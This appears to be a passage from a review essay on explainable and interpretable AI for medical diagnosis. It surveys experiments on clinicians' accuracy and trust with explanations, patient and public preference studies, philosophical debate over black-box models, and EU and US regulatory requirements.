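- **On lay people with a simple task.** They might show volunteers an explanation and ask them to predict the model's answer.
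- **On the intended users with the real task.** For a diagnostic model, clinicians diagnose patients with and without the explanation.

The tests of faithfulness all use proxies, and a large share of the work with people doesn't have clinicians do the real task. Ud Din and colleagues rated eight studies at low risk of bias. The largest randomly assigned 118 lay participants to three kinds of explanation of a system that classified medical images, and those who saw counterfactuals (altered images that would have changed the model's answer) trusted and understood the system most. The twelve clinicians who judged true-or-false statements about additive models had the relevant expertise, but their task was simplified.

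Of the 51 studies in the review, 21 had clinicians only inspect or rate the explanations, without measuring whether diagnoses changed. Four took place in real or nearly real encounters with patients. The median study had ten clinicians.

### Diagnosing with and without an explanation

A prediction can help a doctor even without an explanation, so an experiment on explanations needs a group or a phase with the prediction alone. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs without help, then with an AI prediction, then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. The heat map added 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind it prompted were wrong. Without the middle phase, the heat map would have seemed to add 6 points.

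The clearest positive result is in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, some with AI predictions alone and some with heat maps as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% without heat maps and 83.8% with them, a gain of 4.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the whole gain must have come from the healthy images. The figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of those without heat maps and 77% with them. This is consistent with radiologists checking the highlighted area, finding no lesion, and rejecting the AI's false alarm.

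The type of explanation can also matter. In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice they were told came from an AI program. Radiologists had prepared the advice, which was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two. The experimenters randomly assigned each physician one of two kinds of explanation, either a box around the abnormal area or a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, similar to what a prototype network offers.

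| Advice | Physicians' accuracy with a box | Physicians' accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference between boxes and examples was significant when the advice was right, but not when it was wrong. Physicians spent less time on advice that came with a box and were more likely to accept it quickly whether or not it was correct, which the experimenters call "simple trust". If the advice were right three times in four, boxes would give about 75% correct diagnoses and examples about 70%. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either type is better than a prediction alone.

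Results from real wards are scarce and conflicting. In the review's emergency department study, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays of patients with possible COVID-19. Their diagnoses didn't change, even though the model was accurate. A study at three other centres reported a significant improvement.

### When the model is wrong

The asthma case suggests that the main use of an explanation is to reveal a mistake. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations do this for 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read up to nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, with X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic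 lung disease. Two descriptions came without AI, as a baseline, and another six came with a model's predictions. Three of these predictions were from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps along with the predictions.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as bones thinned by age. The table gives the baseline plus the estimated change in each condition.

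| Source of advice | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model harmed clinicians' performance far more than the standard model improved it. Heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the data are compatible with no benefit. Even at the top of the interval, clinicians would have remained about 4 points worse off than with no AI. The results therefore rule out full recovery of the lost points but not a small benefit, and detecting a benefit of 2.3 points would take more than 4,000 clinicians in the same design.

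This result is discouraging because the maps worked as intended. They highlighted bones when the question was about lungs, so a clinician who understood them could have rejected the advice. Sarah Jabbour told the university's reporters that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The participants were mostly young hospital staff without a radiologist's training, and they answered questions online, so specialists with more time might do better.

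But the results for specialists are similar. In the largest randomised experiment that Ud Din and colleagues found, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical scores. In an eye-tracking study, physicians didn't look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe, which may explain this result. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Wrong predictions lowered their scores by 0.213 without an explanation and by 0.205 with one. Correct predictions raised their scores by 0.190 without an explanation and by 0.146 with one. The differences between the groups were not large compared with the variation among participants.

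Other designs have done better, though in very small samples. One group gave 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Another gave ten clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust more appropriate. Ud Din and colleagues think these formats work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of glancing at a heat map. That is reasonable, but 26 participants across the two studies are too few to establish it.

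### Trust, confidence and accuracy

Researchers often ask clinicians whether an explanation makes them trust a system. Greater trust is desirable only if the system is reliable, and the melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues shows how far trust and accuracy can diverge. Their system lists the characteristics it has detected in a skin lesion, such as grey patterns or an off-centre structureless area, and marks where they are. The 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles without help, then with the system's diagnosis, then with the diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy without help was 66.2%.

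| Measure | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in their own diagnosis (average score) | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system (average score) | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The explanation significantly raised agreement, confidence and trust, but the gain in accuracy was small and not significant (P = 0.34). Agreement with wrong diagnoses, which an explanation is meant to reduce, rose by 4.8 points, though this could be due to chance (interval −1.2 to 10.9).

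Chanda and colleagues report that confidence rose by 12% and trust by 18%, but the average scores rose by only 3% to 4%. The larger figures overstate the gains because they average the percentage changes for individual images. If one score rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% although the mean score is the same. All participants completed the phases in the same order, and the final phase added the system's stated certainty as well as the explanation. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice or from the certainty figure.

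The benefit of the explanation seemed to depend on experience. Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy (examining skin lesions under magnification) gained more from it. Those who rarely performed dermoscopy did best with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy dropped most when they saw the reasons. The correlation was weak, at 0.2, but if it holds, explanations may be least helpful to doctors without specialist training, the group for whom hospitals most want them.

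The same split between opinion and performance appears throughout the imaging literature. The table shows how many studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review explicitly measured each outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect | Mixed, no effect or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians say or show that they understand | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 11 |
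| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Resistance to wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The row for diagnostic decisions looks better than it should because it counts the neurosurgeons as a success. Nearly all of their rise from 82.5% to 88.5% came from the model's prediction, not the explanation. The last row matters most for catching errors, but it includes only six studies. In one of them, ten clinicians went along with the model in 86% of cases, even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases it got wrong.

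Clinicians' reports of how well they understand AI output are also unreliable. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output, the doctors often understood less than they thought. In another study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using increasingly detailed explanations from an AI system. More detail made the system harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, while trust stayed the same.

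In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists lost confidence in a cancer-staging system when an explanation let them check individual lesions and exposed its errors. This loss of trust was a good outcome, but a questionnaire that measured only trust would have made it look like a failure.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a 2024 review, found that explanations raised trust in four of seven imaging studies. A hospital needs to know whether trust rises when the model is right and falls when it is wrong, which requires recording the model's answer and the clinician's for each case. An experiment in which all the advice is correct, such as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), can't show whether trust falls when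 the model is wrong.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which doctors find easier to read than a bar chart or a heat map. But the same model generates the explanation, which may not describe how the model arrived at the diagnosis.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI images, typing the answer instead of choosing from a list. One group had no help. Each of the other three saw output from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step account that ended in a diagnosis. The researchers left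 GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help, in points (95% interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (80% for any of the five) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The step-by-step format scored 7.2 points higher than the plain diagnosis, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. The last column doesn't support this well, since radiologists who saw the step-by-step format followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation.

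Part of the step-by-step format's lead came from more accurate advice. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 diagnosed about 16 of the 20 cases correctly instead of 15, and an extra correct case can raise radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 points. A regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the step-by-step format. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all were wrong, its advantage was no longer significant. On those cases, radiologists scored 90% with the plain diagnosis, 94% with the step-by-step account and 96% with the ranked list, compared with 78% without help. Dropping the other cases also makes a difference harder to detect, so it is unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

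Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed a wrong first choice at least twice as often as the others did. The list resembles the differential diagnosis that doctors learn to write, and this familiar form may have made the advice look more carefully considered than it was.

In an experiment with 85 healthcare practitioners who read chest X-rays with an AI system, written explanations led to significant over-reliance on the system. Adding a heat map to the text reduced the over-reliance, perhaps because practitioners could then check the text against the highlighted parts of the image.

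*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of presenting a medical chatbot's reasons: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 simulated patients with lung disease. The layout had no significant effect on accuracy but did affect time, mental effort and trust. Decision trees took the least effort, flowcharts took the most time, and the practitioners trusted highlighted text most. They chose from three possible answers and were right 97.5% of the time with a reliable chatbot and 95.5% with an unreliable one. Because accuracy was so high, the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement from a better layout.

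### Interpretable models against explained black boxes

A hospital choosing between a readable model and a black box with explanations would want a comparison of clinicians using each on the same patients. None of these experiments made that comparison, though some come close.

In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians each judged ten lung cancer patients before and after seeing predictions from a logistic regression and a Cox model, with SHAP values. When they predicted whether treatment would control the disease, their sensitivity rose from 0.72 to 0.87 and their accuracy from 0.57 to 0.65, while specificity fell slightly. The models were simple enough to read, and for a logistic regression the SHAP values are usually each coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average. The physicians did not see a black-box model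 for comparison. They also never saw the predictions without explanations, so the gain may have come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

Ten radiologists in one study found heat maps and similar methods for prostate MRI hard to interpret, distrusted them and saw no clinical use for them. Seven readers in another study reported better understanding and scored lesions more accurately when they used explanations based on named findings. This favours models that base their predictions on concepts radiologists use, such as concept bottleneck models, but the two studies had different readers and designs.

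The melanoma system also works partly in this way. It predicts each characteristic and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network of the same type, so the readable final step did not visibly reduce accuracy. But clinicians with and without the explanation used the same system, so comparing them does not show whether a black box with a heat map would have helped them less.

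Interpretable designs may not automatically protect clinicians from errors, either. Six clinicians who saw prototypes and scores for named features became more confident in the model's predictions, both correct and wrong.

These experiments all test what a clinician does with one patient at a time, often within a minute or two. The doctors who found the asthma error were instead reading the rules before anyone used them, and they had time to ask colleagues why asthma should lower the risk. So a readable model could be worth having even if it didn't improve decisions at the bedside. But a SHAP plot for thousands of patients might also have shown the developers of a black box that asthma lowered its predictions.

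A fair comparison would have to test both how well doctors can correct a model and how well clinicians diagnose with it. Researchers could plant the same errors in the training data for an additive model and for boosted trees, then have one team of doctors inspect and correct the additive model and another do the same for the trees with SHAP. They would then randomly assign other clinicians to diagnose with the corrected additive model, the corrected trees with SHAP, the trees alone, or no model, and score cases separately according to whether the advice was right. They could also secretly replace the real explanations with scrambled ones, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did. If clinicians decide just as well with the scrambled explanations, they aren't using what the explanations say.

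## What patients, ethicists and regulators ask for

Experiments with clinicians have not settled whether doctors do better with an interpretable model or with a black box whose outputs are explained, so the choice depends partly on values. Researchers have asked the public, patients and doctors how much accuracy they would give up for a model that people can follow. The answers vary widely, mostly because researchers presented very different trade-offs.

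### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses, discuss a policy question and vote on it. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, roughly matched to the English population, who sat for five days and were each paid £500. They had to decide whether AI systems should provide explanations for their decisions when this makes the decisions less accurate.

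The jurors considered four uses of AI and chose one of three systems for each:

- an expert system, which was less accurate than a human expert but whose reasoning anyone could trace from start to end
- a random forest, which was as accurate as an expert and came with a list of the variables that mattered, but not how they mattered
- a deep-learning system, which was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation

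| Use | Votes for expert system | Votes for random forest | Votes for deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they were not very or not at all comfortable with leaving more decisions entirely to machines. But they thought that an accurate diagnosis could save a life, and that a patient who gets a kidney has little need to know why. As one group put it, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." They thought explanations would help job applicants and offenders to improve and to challenge biased decisions.

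The test favoured the black box. The organisers set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match real systems, and the only fully explained system was less accurate than a human expert. On patient records, researchers who compared good readable models with good flexible ones have often measured gaps in AUC of about 0.01. The votes show that people will give up an explanation for a large gain in accuracy, but we can't infer from them whether the same jurors would do so for a gain of one patient in a hundred.

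The question was also about explaining a decision to the person it affects, whereas a doctor who reads a scorecard to find an asthma rule is checking the model. A patient who doesn't want an explanation may still want the doctor to be able to check. One juror wrote that doctors would sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice, especially if it gave no explanation. The choice of witnesses may also have influenced the jurors. The medical sessions included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while the other sessions heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruiters.

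Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law entitling everyone to an explanation in all circumstances might go against citizens' wishes and interests. They add that some medical problems don't need a complex model, in which case there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### How the wording changes the answer

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. Participants usually rated the importance of an AI system being explainable above the middle of the scale. In one study, 261 people rated how important this was for systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The average rating was at least 3.7 out of 5 at every level of accuracy, and only slightly lower for the more accurate systems. But participants did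 not have to give up any accuracy to get an explanation when they gave these ratings.

In two later studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants had to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". The average position was 0.36 points from the middle towards accuracy in one study and 0.32 in the other. The published test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle, and many people must have leaned towards explainability.

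When the stakes were higher, people rated explainability as more important but also moved further towards accuracy on the slider. These answers are compatible, because higher stakes make both mistakes and the inability to check for them more harmful. The slider results are weak evidence about diagnosis, because the slider had no numbers, one end stood for a useless system, and the five uses included vaccine allocation and standby seats on flights but no diagnostic task. Nussberger and colleagues also suspect that defining accuracy in terms of "mistakes" made people value it more.

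In the largest survey, by contrast, most patients preferred a comprehensible system to a more accurate one. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports questionnaires collected from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. One question offered a choice between "a high degree of accuracy" with a clearly comprehensible decision path and "a higher accuracy" without one. Of the 12,563 who answered, 70% chose the comprehensible system, ranging from 63% in Asia to 81% in South America.

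In the juries, only 8% to 14% rejected the black box for the medical tasks. The patients had a much easier choice, because their explainable system was already highly accurate and the question didn't say how much more accurate the alternative was. They also had no time to learn about AI, and about 72% said they knew little or nothing about it, whereas the jurors had heard evidence for days. The survey covered patients who filled in a form at a participating hospital, half of them in radiology departments, so the percentages may not hold for patients in general.

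A discrete choice experiment avoids some of this vagueness. Researchers describe pairs of services that differ in several features, such as accuracy, cost and whether a doctor checks the result, and ask people to pick one. From many such choices they estimate the utility, or value, of each level of each feature. They then often calculate a feature's relative importance:

importance = (utility of its best level − utility of its worst level) / (sum of the same difference over all features)

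This number depends on the levels the researchers chose to offer. Suppose, as an invented example, that each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.05 units and an explanation is worth 0.5.

| Accuracy levels offered | Value of the accuracy range | Importance of accuracy | Importance of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 85% | 0.25 | 33% | 67% |
| 70% to 95% | 1.25 | 71% | 29% |

The same people with the same preferences would seem to put explanation first in one study and accuracy first in the other. In both, they would accept a loss of up to 10 percentage points of accuracy for an explanation, and that limit is more useful to a hospital than knowing which they put first.

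Published results vary as this would predict, although the studies also differed in topic and sample. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) cites a dermatology survey in which explainability had an importance of 26.6% for patients and diagnostic accuracy had 20.6%. About 42% of the patients would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor the clinician could trace its decision. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments covering 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness was the most important feature for 17 of the 30 uses, and the format of the system's results was the least important for nine. The review uses the importance figures only to describe preferences within each study, because the features and levels differed too much for comparison across studies.

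*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,000 US adults chose between pairs of visits where an AI system diagnosed a rash. Compared with a system worse than a general practitioner, one as good as a general practitioner raised the chance that people chose the visit by 19 percentage points, one as good as a specialist by 25, and one better than a specialist by 32. Going from specialist level to above it added only about 8 points, less than having a clinician present (18) or approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (11). The results suggest that people care more about avoiding a poor system than about getting the very best one. The experiment didn't include explainability.

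### What clinicians say

Doctors seem to want explanations more than the jurors did. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, although the survey did not ask them to give up any accuracy. The paper suggests that doctors, unlike patients, are used to making the decision themselves and often have to answer for it.

Interviews published in 2025 found more mixed views. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* concerns software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Most of the clinicians interviewed did not need to know how the program reached its decisions if it was highly accurate. They were ambivalent about whether patients would want explainable AI, since patients rarely see their own recordings, but generally agreed that patients want accurate systems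 that their clinicians can trust. British health professionals interviewed for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* were more worried. Many accepted that complex networks can outperform simple models, but asked how they could justify a treatment to a patient, or defend it in court, without understanding the reasoning behind it.

Interviews can't show how common these views are. The contrast may also reflect the task, because a cardiologist can check the program's reading against the recording without knowing how the program works, whereas a clinician can't check a predicted risk of sepsis this way.

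### Whether proven reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge a model as they judge a drug. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium although its mechanism is uncertain.
2. Evidence that patients did better justified these treatments.
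3. A model that has passed equally good tests, preferably randomised trials, is justified in the same way.
4. A hospital that picks a less accurate model because it is simpler will make more avoidable mistakes, so it needs evidence of a benefit that outweighs them.

London called a blanket preference for simpler models, without such evidence, "a lethal prejudice". The discussion of accuracy in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) lists his warning about less accurate models as the first argument against requiring explanations.

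Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) reach a similar view from the philosophy of computer simulation. They argue that a doctor may trust a black box if it has passed validation and robustness checks, has a good record in use, and is supported by expert knowledge. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) objects that these conditions are too vague to apply, because Durán and Jongsma don't say how accurate or robust a medical model has to be. Under their formal definition, a model is reliable if it is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a poor model could qualify.

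Grote argues that London's comparison with drugs fails. A tablet that works in one hospital will usually work in the next, but a model's performance depends on cameras, labels and the mix of patients. His example is a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that beat specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

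A trial can also miss an error that affects few patients. In one European study, about 3.4% of pneumonia patients had asthma. At that rate, a trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients, the size of one that Cooper and colleagues cite, would include about 59 with asthma, or about 30 in each group. Suppose a model with the asthma error sent all 30 in its group home, and 20% of them died, instead of the 5% who would have died in intensive care. That would add four or five deaths among about 870 patients, a difference that could easily be mistaken for chance. A doctor could find the same error in a readable model before any patient was harmed.

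London can reasonably reply that drugs have rare side effects too, and that regulators deal with them by monitoring patients after approval. The asthma example therefore shows that one trial is not enough, but not that every model must be readable. But monitoring finds an error only after it has harmed people, and only if someone compares outcomes in the right group.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that hospitals should rely on thorough internal and external validation because post hoc explanations can't justify decisions about individual patients. With a heat map, for instance, doctors still have to guess which features of the image the network used. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can still help developers find faults in a model as a whole.

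Other evidence largely supports both parts of their argument. Heat maps gave clinicians little protection against a biased model, but altered images and heat maps helped DeGrave and colleagues discover that COVID-19 networks relied on marks outside the lungs. The argument has less force against models that are readable from the start, such as scorecards, whose rows are the actual calculation. But *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) distinguishes explaining a judgement from justifying it. A doctor can see that smoking adds 1.1 points to a risk score and still need validation data to know whether 1.1 is the right number.

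### Interpretable models as the default

In a 2019 article, Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She would allow a black box only if its developers show that no interpretable model can reach the same accuracy. In support, she claimed that accurate simple models usually exist for data with meaningful features.

London and Rudin disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. London objects to choosing a less accurate model without a compensating benefit. Rudin prefers the interpretable model when accuracy is equal, which does not disadvantage patients. They mainly dispute how often accuracy is equal, which can be measured, and who has to prove it. The evidence so far favours Rudin on many tabular datasets of patient records and London on some imaging tasks. On mammograms, for example, the interpretable model AsymMirai,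 which Rudin co-authored, had an AUC 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the black box it imitated.

Rudin's test has two practical difficulties. First, nobody can prove that no good interpretable model exists, because a better search might find one. A hospital could instead ask for evidence of a serious attempt, such as a tuned scorecard and an additive model tested on the same patients. Second, "the same accuracy" needs a margin. If any lead counts, a black box can win by 0.002 through luck. But a margin wide enough to ignore a lead of 0.05 would lead hospitals to choose interpretable models that miss more diagnoses.

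Grote supports interpretable design with reservations. He distinguishes a "strong" version, which uses models such as small decision trees and regressions, from a "moderate" one, which builds readable parts into a neural network. He thinks a regression or tree is unlikely to replace a network that does exceptionally well at a clinical task, particularly with images. He finds the moderate version more promising than post hoc explanation or relying on validation alone, because doctors can check whether such a model uses medical knowledge. His main example is the prototype network for breast masses by Barnett and colleagues.

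He also lists what is still unknown, including whether such networks reduce diagnostic errors and how their accuracy compares with an ordinary network's. Barnett and colleagues compared their network with a black box, but on too few images to show whether the difference was real. The little evidence on diagnostic errors is discouraging, because prototypes raised a few clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as in correct ones.

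Grote admits that the remaining choice may depend on values. He would give up some accuracy to get a model whose behaviour is well understood and stable across hospitals, rather than use one that is usually excellent but can fail badly. This is a reason to choose interpretable models only if they are more stable. When Freitas da Cruz moved kidney-injury models between hospitals, the random forest was more stable than the regression, so a hospital can't assume that a simple model will be stable.

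### Whether a less accurate model can help patients more

Hatherley and colleagues go further than Rudin, arguing that an interpretable model can be the better choice even when it is less accurate. A model helps patients only if doctors act on it sensibly, and people tend to reject algorithms they don't understand, even ones that have performed well. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas, because they would judge those areas themselves. For that purpose, knowing why the program marked an area might matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

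A less accurate but interpretable model could help as many patients as a black box if doctors acted on more of its warnings. Suppose a black box flags 90 of 100 sick patients and doctors act on 70% of its warnings, so that 63 patients benefit. To match this, doctors would have to act on 74% of the warnings from a scorecard that flags 85 patients, or 90% from one that flags only 70. The argument is therefore plausible for small accuracy gaps and weak for large ones.

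The case for a less accurate but interpretable model also needs evidence that doctors use interpretable models more, and use them well. In the melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, adding an explanation raised clinicians' agreement with the system from 77.1% to 79.5%. At those rates, doctors would accept about as many correct flags from a model with explanations that flagged 87 sick patients as from one without them that flagged 90. But agreement seemed to rise at least as much when the system was wrong, so the explanations did not clearly help doctors use it better. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a less accurate interpretable model may improve patients' health, and they give no example of one that did. Their conclusion that hospitals shouldn't automatically prefer the most accurate model is well supported, because accuracy on stored records doesn't guarantee better outcomes.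 Justifying the choice of a less accurate model in a particular case would take a trial.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, reply to London that interpretability affects who is accountable for a misdiagnosis, even when the harm is the same. They imagine a model that diagnoses a COVID-19 patient with a common cold, after which the patient is sent home. If the doctor could see the model's faulty reasoning, she is partly to blame for following it. If she couldn't, more of the blame falls on the people who developed and validated the model.

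This is a reason for courts to care about interpretability, but it doesn't obviously favour patients or doctors. A readable model gives a doctor the chance to prevent harm, but also makes her liable if she misses the fault, perhaps after a minute's glance at a graph. Yoon and colleagues describe a 2018 US case in which a woman died after her doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs recommended by a decision-support program, although they were medically unsuitable for her. A court ruled in favour of both the doctor and the software company, but an appeals court later overturned the ruling.

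### What the rules require

Of the main rules and guidelines for diagnostic models, none simply bans black boxes.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting standard for research papers | A full account of the data, methods, model and performance | Not required |
| PROBAST+AI | Tool for judging studies | Sound data and analysis | Not required |
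| EU AI Act | Not yet binding on medical devices | Documented accuracy, usable output and human oversight | Users must be able to interpret the output |
| US test of independent review | In force | A basis that clinicians can review | Needed only for an exemption |

TRIPOD+AI (Collins et al., 2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test clinical prediction models, whether by regression or machine learning. Researchers who follow it report where the patients came from, how they divided the data and chose settings, how they measured discrimination and calibration, and how they addressed fairness between patient groups. They also describe the model in enough detail for others to run it on new patients. A neural network can meet that item if its developers release the code and weights, while Epic's first sepsis model, a plain regression, would not have met it because the company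 kept the formula secret.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is for reviewers of studies on prediction models. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, grouped under participants and data sources, predictors, outcomes, and analysis. Reviewers can use it to mark down a study in which researchers selected features using data from all the patients before cross-validation. A carelessly tested scorecard would get a worse rating than a carefully tested neural network.

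The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closest to a legal demand for interpretability. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. This covers most diagnostic software. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it.

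Interpreting an output is a weaker requirement than following the computation. A radiologist who knows that a score of 8 means a 5% chance of cancer, and for which women the score is unreliable, can interpret it without knowing how the network produced it. A developer could therefore probably comply with a well-documented black box. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses. That list includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

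These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026 the duties do not yet apply, but diagnostic software already has to meet the EU's medical device rules, which require manufacturers to provide clinical evidence of safety and performance.

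In the United States, interpretability can help a developer avoid medical-device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, a health professional can "independently review the basis" for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. Yoon and colleagues point out that the wording leaves open whether the clinician must understand the whole model or only part of it. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance recommends a plain-language description of the program's logic, its data and the results of its validation. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the independent-review condition is set by the Act.

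The exemption never covers software that analyses medical images, however readable it is. Software that does not qualify can still reach the market as a medical device if the developer shows that it is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Bracic and colleagues report that the agency has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, and many of them are neural networks for images.

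Under this arrangement, developers who make a model's reasoning open to review face less outside scrutiny of its accuracy. A scorecard whose rows are easy to understand can still have badly wrong weights or a cut-off that misses a third of cases, as the Alvarado score's cut-off did in Istanbul. In a survey by Bracic and colleagues, people were more likely to choose an AI system that the agency had approved, but a readable model that qualifies for the exemption would never go through that review.
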